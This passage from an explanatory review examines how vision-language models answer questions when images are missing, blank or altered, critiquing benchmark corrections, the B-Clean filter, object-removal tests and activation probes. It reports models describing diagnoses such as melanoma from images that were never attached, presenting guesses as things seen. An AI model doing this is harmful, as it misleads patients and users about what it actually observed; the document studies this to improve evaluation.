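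In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and falsely stated that an image was attached. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

This resembles the earlier case of "What covers the ground?", which people asked only when they could see snow. Patients are more likely to ask about a mole that looks unusual, so a request for a diagnosis is weak evidence of disease. Ahmed and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that images tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy. The inference may be a reasonable guess, but the model presented it as something visible in the patient's image.

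### Correcting benchmark scores for chance

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without images. Without images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were near the top.

Random guessing accounts for part of this, and the correction for chance that Schmalfuss and colleagues used applies here too. If a model works out some of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability c of guessing correctly, the share it works out is:

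(accuracy − c) ÷ (1 − c)

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images. Its accuracy with images was 61.5%, so the ratio is 0.71. The questions have five options, so c is 20%. By the formula, GPT-5.1 could work out about 30% of the answers without images and 52% with them, a corrected ratio of 0.57.

The table applies this correction to every result for which Asadi and colleagues give exact counts. They describe MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions, as having five options per question, and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, as having four.

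| Benchmark | Model | No images | With images | Ratio | Ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
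| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The average ratio falls from 0.63 to 0.47, so nearly half of the above-chance accuracy remains without images. The figures for MMMU-Pro are less certain because the benchmark also has a version with up to ten options. With ten options, GPT-5.1's corrected ratio would be 0.57 instead of 0.45.

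The correction matters most for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark from which the researchers used only yes/no questions. A model that scored 75% with images and 50% without them by guessing at random would have a ratio of 0.67 before the correction and zero after it. The two remaining benchmarks are both about videos. Video-MME has four options per question, and Video-MMMU is mostly multiple-choice.

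Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the additional accuracy that images provided. This is a very weak test on yes/no questions, because random guessing scores 50% without images and images can add at most another 50 points. The claim also conflicts with the counts for Gemini 3 Pro. Images added nearly 37 points to its no-image score of 32.1% on MicroVQA and 39.9 points to its no-image score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a separate run.

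Even a corrected ratio of 0.57 doesn't mean that 57% of a model's answers ignored the image when it was present. A patient's age and symptoms might suggest the right diagnosis, and the model might still use the scan to confirm it. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026), which compares a model's answers with and without the image, treats the comparison only as a proxy.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

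In another test, on three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and that it should guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and the same in 2. If the instruction made no difference and the categories were independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tries.

The researchers suggest that a model responding as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. This is possible, but the new instruction also asked for a reason for the answer and came after an instruction to answer based on the image. The experiment tested only one model, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism.

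The result still matters for benchmark designers. Many of them tell a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image, and this method may miss some.

The prompts for the main scores also named the benchmark, which could help the models. In a test on Gemini 3 Pro, naming the benchmark raised its accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The model may have learned the style of these benchmarks, or some of the actual questions, in training. The multiple-choice prompts also required the model to select one answer, which discourages it from pointing out that the image is missing.

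### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of four-option questions about chest X-rays, using only the text. As a question-only baseline, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included these questions.

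On test questions it hadn't trained on, the model outperformed all the frontier VLMs in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations similar to the reference ones, including visual findings, so an explanation that describes an X-ray is poor evidence that a model used one.

The comparison with radiologists favors the text-only model, because radiologists don't prepare for a test by studying 100,000 of its questions and answers. The question-only model of 2015 had a similar advantage over people who couldn't see the image. The text-only model could not distinguish two patients whose X-rays came with the same question and options. Its score shows that ReXVQA's questions contain strong clues to their answers, but it doesn't show that the frontier VLMs used those clues.

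### Removing questions that models answer without images

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for removing such questions from an existing benchmark. Each model being compared first answers every question without images. B-Clean deletes any question that at least one model answers correctly, and the models then answer the rest with images. An optional step trains a text-only model and deletes the questions it can answer, but the researchers skipped this step in their test.

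Some deletions are due to luck. If three models guess independently and each question has n options, the share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly is:

1 − (1 − 1/n)³

This is 49% for five options and 58% for four.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Removed | Expected from three random guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 49% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 49% |
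| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 58% |

B-Clean's removal of a question therefore doesn't prove that the text reveals its answer. Suppose that, for each question, either at least one of the three models can get the answer from the text or all three guess independently. About 55% of MicroVQA, 50% of MedXpertQA-MM and 41% of MMMU-Pro would then be answerable from the text.

On MicroVQA, the three models' correct answers overlapped little. If their successes had been unrelated, B-Clean would have removed 79% of the questions, close to the actual 77%. Obvious clues in the text should have led all three models to many of the same correct answers, so either the models used different clues or much of their success was luck.

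The filter used for MMStar has a milder form of the same weakness, since it removed a question only if at least three of eight models answered correctly. If all eight had guessed at random, the filter would still have removed 32% of four-option questions, and it actually removed 48%.

The next table shows the models' accuracy with images, before and after B-Clean.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
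|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that the models do use images. None of the three models had answered any of the remaining 428 questions correctly without images, but with images they answered 67–73% correctly. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim models never use images or that all high benchmark scores are invalid.

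On MicroVQA, the scores fell to around the 20% expected from guessing, but B-Clean partly causes this drop. It keeps only questions that every model got wrong without images, so a model that repeats its image-free answer is certain to be wrong again, which could explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance. The deleted questions were probably also easier on average.

Images still helped GPT-5.1 on the full version of MicroVQA. It answered about 641 questions correctly with images and 456 without them, so at least 185 of its correct answers were to questions it had missed without images. Guessing again on the 586 missed questions would have given it only about 117 more correct answers.

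The researchers warn that scores after B-Clean are useful only for comparing the models included in the process. Even those comparisons need care, because a cleaned benchmark has far fewer questions. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 by about five questions, and on MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 moved ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but the loss of GPT-5.1's original 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is harder to attribute to chance.

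### A benchmark where accuracy collapses

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) found a very different result in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. They took 540 images and their original questions from 21 public benchmarks. The questions cover subjects such as charts, text in images, spatial relations and everyday physics. For each image, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four harder questions. It based three of them partly on the original question or on a series of simpler questions about the image, and wrote the fourth from the image alone.

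Eleven VLMs answered the questions with images, and the six smaller open models also answered them without images.

| Model | Original questions, with images | Original questions, no images | Questions written from the image, with images | Questions written from the image, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
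| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |

Without images, the models kept only 10–15% of their accuracy on the original questions. The models in *Mirage* had kept 70–80%.

Qwen3.5-9B probably did worse on the new questions because they were harder. They were written to be extremely challenging, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers to the questions written from the image alone. Singla and colleagues also interpret the lower scores as a sign that models rely on the wording of questions. But in their no-image test, Qwen3.5-9B scored only 8.7% on the original questions from the text alone, compared with 69.3% with images, so the text can't account for most of its success.

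The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. Its accuracy on questions from unfamiliar sources rose from 40.9% to as much as 58.4%. They describe this as reducing the model's reliance on text, but better reasoning or formatting could also have raised accuracy. Testing the model without images before and after training would help separate these explanations.

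### Why the results differ

The format of the answers probably explains much of the gap. Random guessing scores 20% on questions with five options and 25% on questions with four, so scores of 5–9% suggest that the models had no options or did not pick one. The new questions, at least, are open-ended. A model that isn't shown a receipt, for example, has almost no chance of guessing its total. The question-only model of 2015 also did far better on yes/no questions than on open-ended ones.

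Low accuracy also doesn't mean the models noticed the missing images. The invented licence plate number would count as a mirage on Phantom-0 and as an ordinary wrong answer on a benchmark. A model could produce mirages for every question and still score close to zero.

The subject matter differs too. Medical and college-level questions often include a case description, and a model with enough general knowledge may be able to answer from that alone. Ahmed and colleagues provide evidence that subject matter and benchmark design affect how much the image helps. In their collection of questions from ten fields, including X-rays, documents and video frames, the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points depending on the field.

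They also found that, for 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. This figure has the same problem as B-Clean, because it counts every question on which any of the five made a lucky guess. At least one of five random guessers would be right on 67% of five-option questions and 76% of four-option ones. The actual figure is lower, presumably because some questions were open-ended or the models sometimes declined to answer.

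Model size may also matter, because larger models know more and might guess better. Singla and colleagues didn't test commercial models without images, partly because of the cost. The six small models also hadn't trained on this benchmark's questions, so their low scores don't rule out hidden patterns like those the text-only model learned from ReXVQA. Training a question-only baseline on these questions would test for such patterns.

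### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to use the image when the question already makes the answer likely. The lowest training loss possible without the image exceeds the lowest loss possible with it by:

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H is entropy, as before. Suppose 90% of bananas in the training photographs are yellow, 10% are green, and the photograph always shows the colour clearly. The second term is then zero, and ignoring the photograph increases the loss by −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33. If the colours were equally common, the increase would be 0.69. Using the image is better in both cases, but the advantage shrinks as one answer becomes more common.

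Ordinary training data contains no questions with missing or unrelated images, so a model never learns how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples by pairing each training question with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model learned to answer only when the image was correct. In an earlier training stage, the part of the model that passes image information to the language model had been trained to distinguish correct images from incorrect ones.

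They tested ten open models. Before the extra training, when the image was blank or wrong, the models answered as if it supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. Their judge, which received a description of the image the model was shown, was more accurate than the text-only judge described earlier but still overestimated the number of mirages.

The rate fell with model size, from 45.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The prompt had an even larger effect, as telling the 7-billion-parameter model to answer directly raised its rate on a separate set of questions from 44.7% to 89.9%. The instructions in *Mirage* to select exactly one answer may have had a similar effect.

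After the extra training, the ten models' rates ranged from 2.9% to 18.1%. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, averaged over four training runs.

| Image | Response measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Failure to answer the question | 2.6% | 14.8% |

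Even before the extra training, the model produced far fewer mirages with wrong images than with blank ones, so the content of the image affected its responses. The hardest case was a wrong image from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. But the training also made the model more likely to refuse to answer questions about the correct image.

When the researchers trained the model with only correct and blank images, it stopped producing mirages for blank images but still produced them for 91.6% of wrong images. It had learned to detect a blank image but not to check whether an image matched the question.

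## Changing the evidence inside the image, and looking inside the model

Withholding the whole image can't show which part of an image a model uses. Researchers have tried to find out by hiding or replacing the object a question is about, and by examining the numbers a model computes while it answers.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence inside images and looked inside open VLMs. Their main test was POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a photograph contains a named object, such as a baseball glove. They used 300 of its questions, and the correct answer to 149 is "yes".

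### Dropping image tokens at random

Lan and colleagues first deleted a random share of the image tokens before passing the rest to the language model. With 75% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of their accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

Random deletion rarely removes a whole object, so this result is weak evidence that the models barely need the image. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as a 24 × 24 grid of 576 tokens. An object covering 8% of the image takes up about 46 tokens, and 11 or 12 of them should survive. The probability that all 46 are deleted is 0.75⁴⁶, or less than one in 500,000. Even a four-token object would disappear completely only 32% of the time. Lan and colleagues also point out that the encoder may have mixed information between tokens, so the surviving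 tokens could carry some information from the deleted ones.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, found that the choice of which image tokens to remove makes a large difference. They asked VLMs to list the objects in a photograph and replaced some of the image tokens with an average token that contained nothing specific to the photograph.

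| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B named the object | InternVL3.5-8B named the object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 83.3% |
| A random 48% | 54.8% | 81.7% |
| Only those overlapping the object (8% for LLaVA, 10–13% for InternVL) | 19.4% | 33.2% |

Deleting nearly half the tokens at random lowered LLaVA's score by about 3 points, while deleting just the 8% belonging to the object lowered it by almost 39. The small effect of random deletion on POPE is therefore weak evidence that models ignore objects.

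Schaumlöffel and colleagues chose photographs that favour this result. They kept only those in which a model identified the object before software erased it but not afterwards. This excluded photographs in which the model could still name the object from the rest of the scene, so the experiment can't show how common those are.

### Covering most of the photograph

Lan and colleagues also replaced each photograph with a black image. The seven models' accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, close to chance.

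The models weren't guessing, though. When the test also allowed the answer "unknown", six of the seven answered "no" to nearly every question about a black image. "No" is the right answer for a black image, and it matches the original label for half of the questions.

The same labels make accuracy hard to interpret when only part of the photograph is black. If the original photograph has no glove, "no" stays correct however much of it is covered, so the accuracy of a model that outputs "no" whenever it detects no object can't fall below about 50%. With three quarters of each photograph covered, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 78%, a loss of 19 of the 47 points it could lose this way. The object might also have been visible in the uncovered quarter.

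Lan and colleagues took the models' rare use of "unknown" as a sign that they can't express uncertainty well. That criticism is unfair for black images, where "no" is correct, but fairer for photographs mixed with 75% random noise. On those, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B never chose "unknown", although Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%.

### Hiding or replacing one object

To test whether the models relied on the object in question, Lan and colleagues used the POPE photographs that contained it. Software found the object and traced its outline, and the researchers blacked out either the object's pixels or the whole rectangular box around it. In a third version, an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one. The table shows how often six of the models still said the original object was there.

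| Model | Original photograph | Object's pixels black | Whole box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The black shapes and boxes are weak tests of grounding. When the software blacks out exactly a giraffe's pixels, it leaves a black giraffe shape, which is easy to recognise.

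Image-editing software has trouble with such outlines too. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) describes programs that use the outline of a gap as a clue and draw the removed object back in. Covering the whole box, which hides the outline, lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's "yes" rate from 90% to 74%. It also hides some of the surroundings, so the outline may not account for the whole difference.

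Covering an object with a black box also leaves open whether the object is still there. If a box covers a baseball player's hand, a person might reasonably guess that there is a glove behind it. Replacing the object removes this ambiguity. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 34% of the time when the object was replaced, but 84% of the time when it was covered with a black box.

The results also depend on the benchmark. When the box was black, the seven models answered "yes" in 44–84% of cases on POPE but only 20–45% on MME.

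Replacement is the best of the three tests, because the correct answer should always become "no". The models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. A general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't explain this, because the same six models wrongly answered "yes" only 1–12% of the time on ordinary photographs without the named object, in the version that allowed "unknown". Something left in the edited photographs must have made "yes" more likely.

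A model may keep its answer after an edit because the rest of the scene still suggests it. A baseball field and a player in uniform make a glove likely even if the player is now holding something else. The edit may also leave evidence for the original answer. According to *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026), a removed object's shadow can remain, and other objects of the same kind may still be in view. If an editor replaces one of two chairs, "yes" is still the right answer to whether there is a chair.

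Lan and colleagues tried to limit such problems by keeping only questions with a single identifiable target and checking the replacements by hand, which left 117 photographs. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) sets out a stricter rule for edited road scenes, which excludes a scene if anything left behind still identifies the erased object, such as the red glare of a car's taillights. Asking people the same questions about the 117 edited photographs would have shown how many of the "yes" answers were reasonable.

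Removing an object from an image can also change a model's answer almost completely. In one example from *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a model had to judge the description "Children running near ducks" against a photograph. Erasing the ducks changed the model's answer probabilities by 0.996, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means no overlap. This is one of several examples chosen for their large effects, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

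### A smaller margin and the same answer

A model's "yes" can survive an edit that removes most of its support. To measure this, Lan and colleagues calculated the *decision margin*, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A positive margin means that "yes" is more likely, a negative one that "no" is, and zero that they are equally likely. Suppose a model answers a question about a baseball glove, and "yes" and "no" are the only answers with any probability:

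| Photograph | p(yes) | p(no) | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 1% | 4.60 | Yes |
| Glove's pixels black | 90% | 10% | 2.20 | Yes |
| Glove replaced | 74% | 26% | 1.05 | Yes |

The odds of "yes" fall from 99:1 to less than 3:1, but the answer stays the same. A test that records only the answer, like the same-answer test of 2016, would show no effect.

The margins in this example are close to the averages Lan and colleagues report for the photographs that contained the object. Those averages were 4.56 for the originals, 2.20 with the object's pixels blacked out, 1.14 with the box blacked out, 1.05 with the object replaced and −0.14 for a black image. Lan and colleagues don't name the model or models that produced them.

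Replacing the object alone lowers the margin by 3.51, about three quarters of the 4.70 drop between the original photograph and a black image. By this measure, most of the support for "yes" depended on the object, though Lan and colleagues stress how much remains after the object has gone. The comparison isn't exact, because the replacement adds evidence against the original object as well as removing evidence for it.

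The effects also varied widely between photographs. Blacking out the object's pixels lowered the margin for 86% of them, but by more than 1 for only 62%. After a replacement, the average probability of "yes" was 60%, lower than the 74% that a margin of 1.05 would give for a single photograph. Some answers must therefore have changed to "no" while others remained strongly "yes".

In another test, the researchers asked the model to list likely objects in the image and ranked every possible first token of the reply by its probability. The named object had a median rank of 85 with the original photographs and 458 after the replacement. The researchers concluded that the model represents the object only weakly even when it is visible. A rank of 85 is poor evidence for this, because a list can begin with any other object or with a word like "The". The drop after the replacement is more informative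 and suggests that the object did influence the reply.

Lan and colleagues also looked for a cause in the image encoder and found that tokens from different parts of the image become more alike in its later layers, which might make it harder for the language model to use local details. This may contribute, but the tokens can't have become interchangeable. In the experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, replacing the 8% of tokens that overlap an object did more harm than replacing a random 8%, which lowered LLaVA's score by only 1.5 points.

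### Comparing the regions that people and models use

An older approach is to record which parts of an image people need and compare them with the parts a model gives weight to. Selvaraju and colleagues trained HINT with human records from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016).

The paid workers who sharpened the blurred photographs saw both the question and its answer. Workers who saw only the question sometimes stopped sharpening too soon, for instance after finding two of three players. The task was to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. Other people then answered from the partly sharpened photographs and scored 78.7%, compared with 80.0% for the originals, so the sharpened regions contained nearly everything they needed.

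To compare these records with a model's attention, Das and colleagues divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the 196 cells once by human attention and once by the model's, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and random maps give 0. The second column of results uses only human maps that did not favour the centre of the image.

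| Map compared with a human map | All human maps | Human maps that avoid the centre |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| ATT, attention based on the whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model, which doesn't receive the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

The saliency model predicts where people look when they view a photograph freely for three seconds. It matched the human maps much better than the VQA models did, but largely because both its maps and the human maps favour the centre. A map that highlighted the middle of every image scored 0.458. On human maps focused away from the centre, ATT did better than the saliency model, so its attention followed the question to some extent. This comparison puts the saliency model at a disadvantage, because it excludes the maps that model was likely to match.

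A low correlation doesn't prove that a model used the wrong evidence. Das and colleagues noted that an attention map covering any area that includes the cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?" They also noted that people could probably still answer with random pixels blacked out, much as VLMs can with random tokens missing. Often there is no single region a model has to use. The experiments with HINT also showed that attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

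### Testing with relevant and irrelevant objects

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, avoided attention weights by changing what the model receives. Their measure, FPVG, applies to models that take a list of detected objects as input. The model answers each question three times, once with all the objects, once with only the relevant ones and once with only the irrelevant ones. It passes if

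answer(all) = answer(relevant) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant)

Suppose the question is "What color is the cup?" and the model answers "blue" when it receives all the objects. To pass, it must also answer "blue" when it receives only the cup, and something else when it receives everything except the cup. "Blue" doesn't have to be the correct answer. A model that says "blue" regardless of the image fails the second condition. "Faithful" means that the measure reflects what the model relied on, and "plausible" means that a person would consider those objects relevant.

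The researchers tested models on GQA, which lists the relevant objects for most of its questions. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with only irrelevant objects | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 60.2% | 44.3% | 22.6% |
| BUTD | 55.5% | 44.3% | 25.4% |
| BUTD with HINT | 55.6% | 43.0% | 26.0% |
| OSCAR+ | 70.5% | 50.2% | 26.4% |
| BUTD with VisFIS | 57.1% | 43.3% | 32.6% |
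| VLR | 57.3% | 36.0% | 36.2% |

OSCAR+ was about 13 points more accurate than VLR, which was designed to retrieve answers from the relevant objects, but it passed on fewer questions. HINT raised BUTD's pass rate by only 0.6 points, which fits Shrestha and colleagues' finding that HINT's gains had little to do with the regions it rewarded. VisFIS, a later method that combines several such training goals, raised BUTD's pass rate by about 7 points.

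100% isn't a realistic target for these pass rates, although they look very low. A model that relies entirely on the right object, and guesses when that object is missing, would pass on only 50% of yes/no questions, because half its guesses would match its original answer by chance. A model that tossed a coin all three times would pass on 25%. On open questions, a well-grounded model could score much higher, since its guess would rarely match its original answer.

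Incomplete lists of relevant objects cause further errors. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a soccer player's jersey. If the list names only one player, the "irrelevant" objects may include teammates in the same jersey. A well-grounded model will then give the same answer and fail the test. The choice of object detector also affects the results. With the detector that OSCAR+ uses, BUTD passed on 33.2% of questions instead of 25.4%, which put it ahead of OSCAR+.

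The measure is more useful for comparing questions within one model. Reich and colleagues trained BUTD on a version of GQA in which the common answers differ between training and testing, as they do in VQA-CP. The percentages below are converted from their reported ratios of correct to incorrect answers.

| BUTD's answers | Correct on familiar data | Correct with changed common answers |
|---|---|---|
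| Questions passed | 57% | 44% |
| Questions failed | 53% | 30% |

On familiar data, grounding made little difference to BUTD's accuracy. When the usual answers no longer worked, its accuracy fell by 14 points on questions where it passed the grounding test and by 23 on those where it failed. The other models showed the same pattern, although VLR lost almost nothing on either group. Grounding may not fully explain the difference, because the questions a model passes may also be easier in other ways.

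### Looking for image-free answers inside a model

FPVG requires a list of relevant objects, which most questions don't have. *Mirage Probes* instead uses a VLM's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing its input, to investigate whether the model sometimes answers as if it had no image even when it has one.

No one can tell this from a single response, so they compared each model's responses with and without the image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image. They left out ambiguous cases, in which the model answered without the image but its answer or wording differed from its response with the image.

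For example, "The X-ray shows a fractured rib" and "The X-ray shows a broken rib" share five of their six words, so their similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. If the researchers counted these as the same answer, the response would be mirage-like.

These labels describe a model's behaviour but don't show what caused it. A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image to confirm it. The non-mirage-like label depends only on the response without the image, so if the model declines to answer without it, its answer with the image gets that label no matter how little it used the image.

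To stop the topic of a question from giving away the label, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. If some versions led to mirage-like responses and others didn't, they took one of each as a contrastive pair, with the same image and nearly the same question. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the label from the activations. The simplest is a logistic probe:

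p(mirage-like) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a vector of activations from the run with the image, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability. A *difference probe* replaces h with h(with image) − h(without image). As a check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses alone. The table shows accuracy after training on contrastive pairs for two VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Guessing would score 50%.

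| Model and benchmark | Words of the response | Logistic probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The 97.4% is less impressive than it looks because a difference probe uses activations from the run without the image, and the researchers assigned the labels based on the response from that same run. The probe may only detect that the model was about to decline, or had declined. It also requires a second run of the model without the image, and anyone who does that can read the response directly.

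The logistic probe is a better test because it uses only the run with the image. Its 75.0% for Ovis on VQA-RAD is well above both chance and the 61.9% from the words alone, so the activations seem to contain some information about the label. The evidence is much weaker elsewhere. On MedXpertQA, the probes for Ovis had only 18 contrastive examples, and the lead over the word classifier is about 1 point. The paper states that logistic probes beat the word classifier for every model, benchmark and part of the network, but in its appendix, the Ovis probe using activations from another part of each layer scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the 66.7% from the words.

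### Clues in the text or invented images

The researchers suggest that two processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from clues in the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Removing clues from the questions might prevent the first kind of mirage but not the second.

To measure how much the text helps, they introduced the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

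PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

Both probabilities are for the model without an image. If the actual question raises the probability of the correct answer from 25% to 50%, PHI is log 2, or 0.69. If the question makes the correct answer less likely, PHI is negative.

For Ovis, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. This means the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro, but only two thirds as likely on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers concluded that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from invented images, while those on the other two benchmarks come from both processes.

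The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. PHI measures whether the text leads to the correct answer, but a mirage-like response can be wrong. A model that answers "no" to every question about an X-ray could have a low PHI without inventing any image. PHI and the mirage label also don't contrast sharply, with correlations of −0.36 on VQA-RAD and −0.23 on MMMU-Pro. Training separate probes on questions that needed the image and questions that didn't might have made the labels easier to predict if each group had its own process, but it didn't.

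The two processes may be impossible to tell apart from answers alone. Ahmed and colleagues describe a mirage as the result of filling in the missing image with those that the question makes likely:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

The sum is over all possible images. If 90% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow, a model that internally represents a typical banana will favour "yellow", and so will a model that has only learned that "yellow" usually follows such questions. When both have learned the training data accurately, the sum equals p(answer | question), and the two models agree on the probability of each answer.

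Separating the two processes would require changing the model's activations. Researchers could, for instance, alter the activations that supposedly represent an invented X-ray and check whether the model's description of it changes to match. *Mirage Probes* includes no such intervention and presents the two processes as a hypothesis to test in this way.
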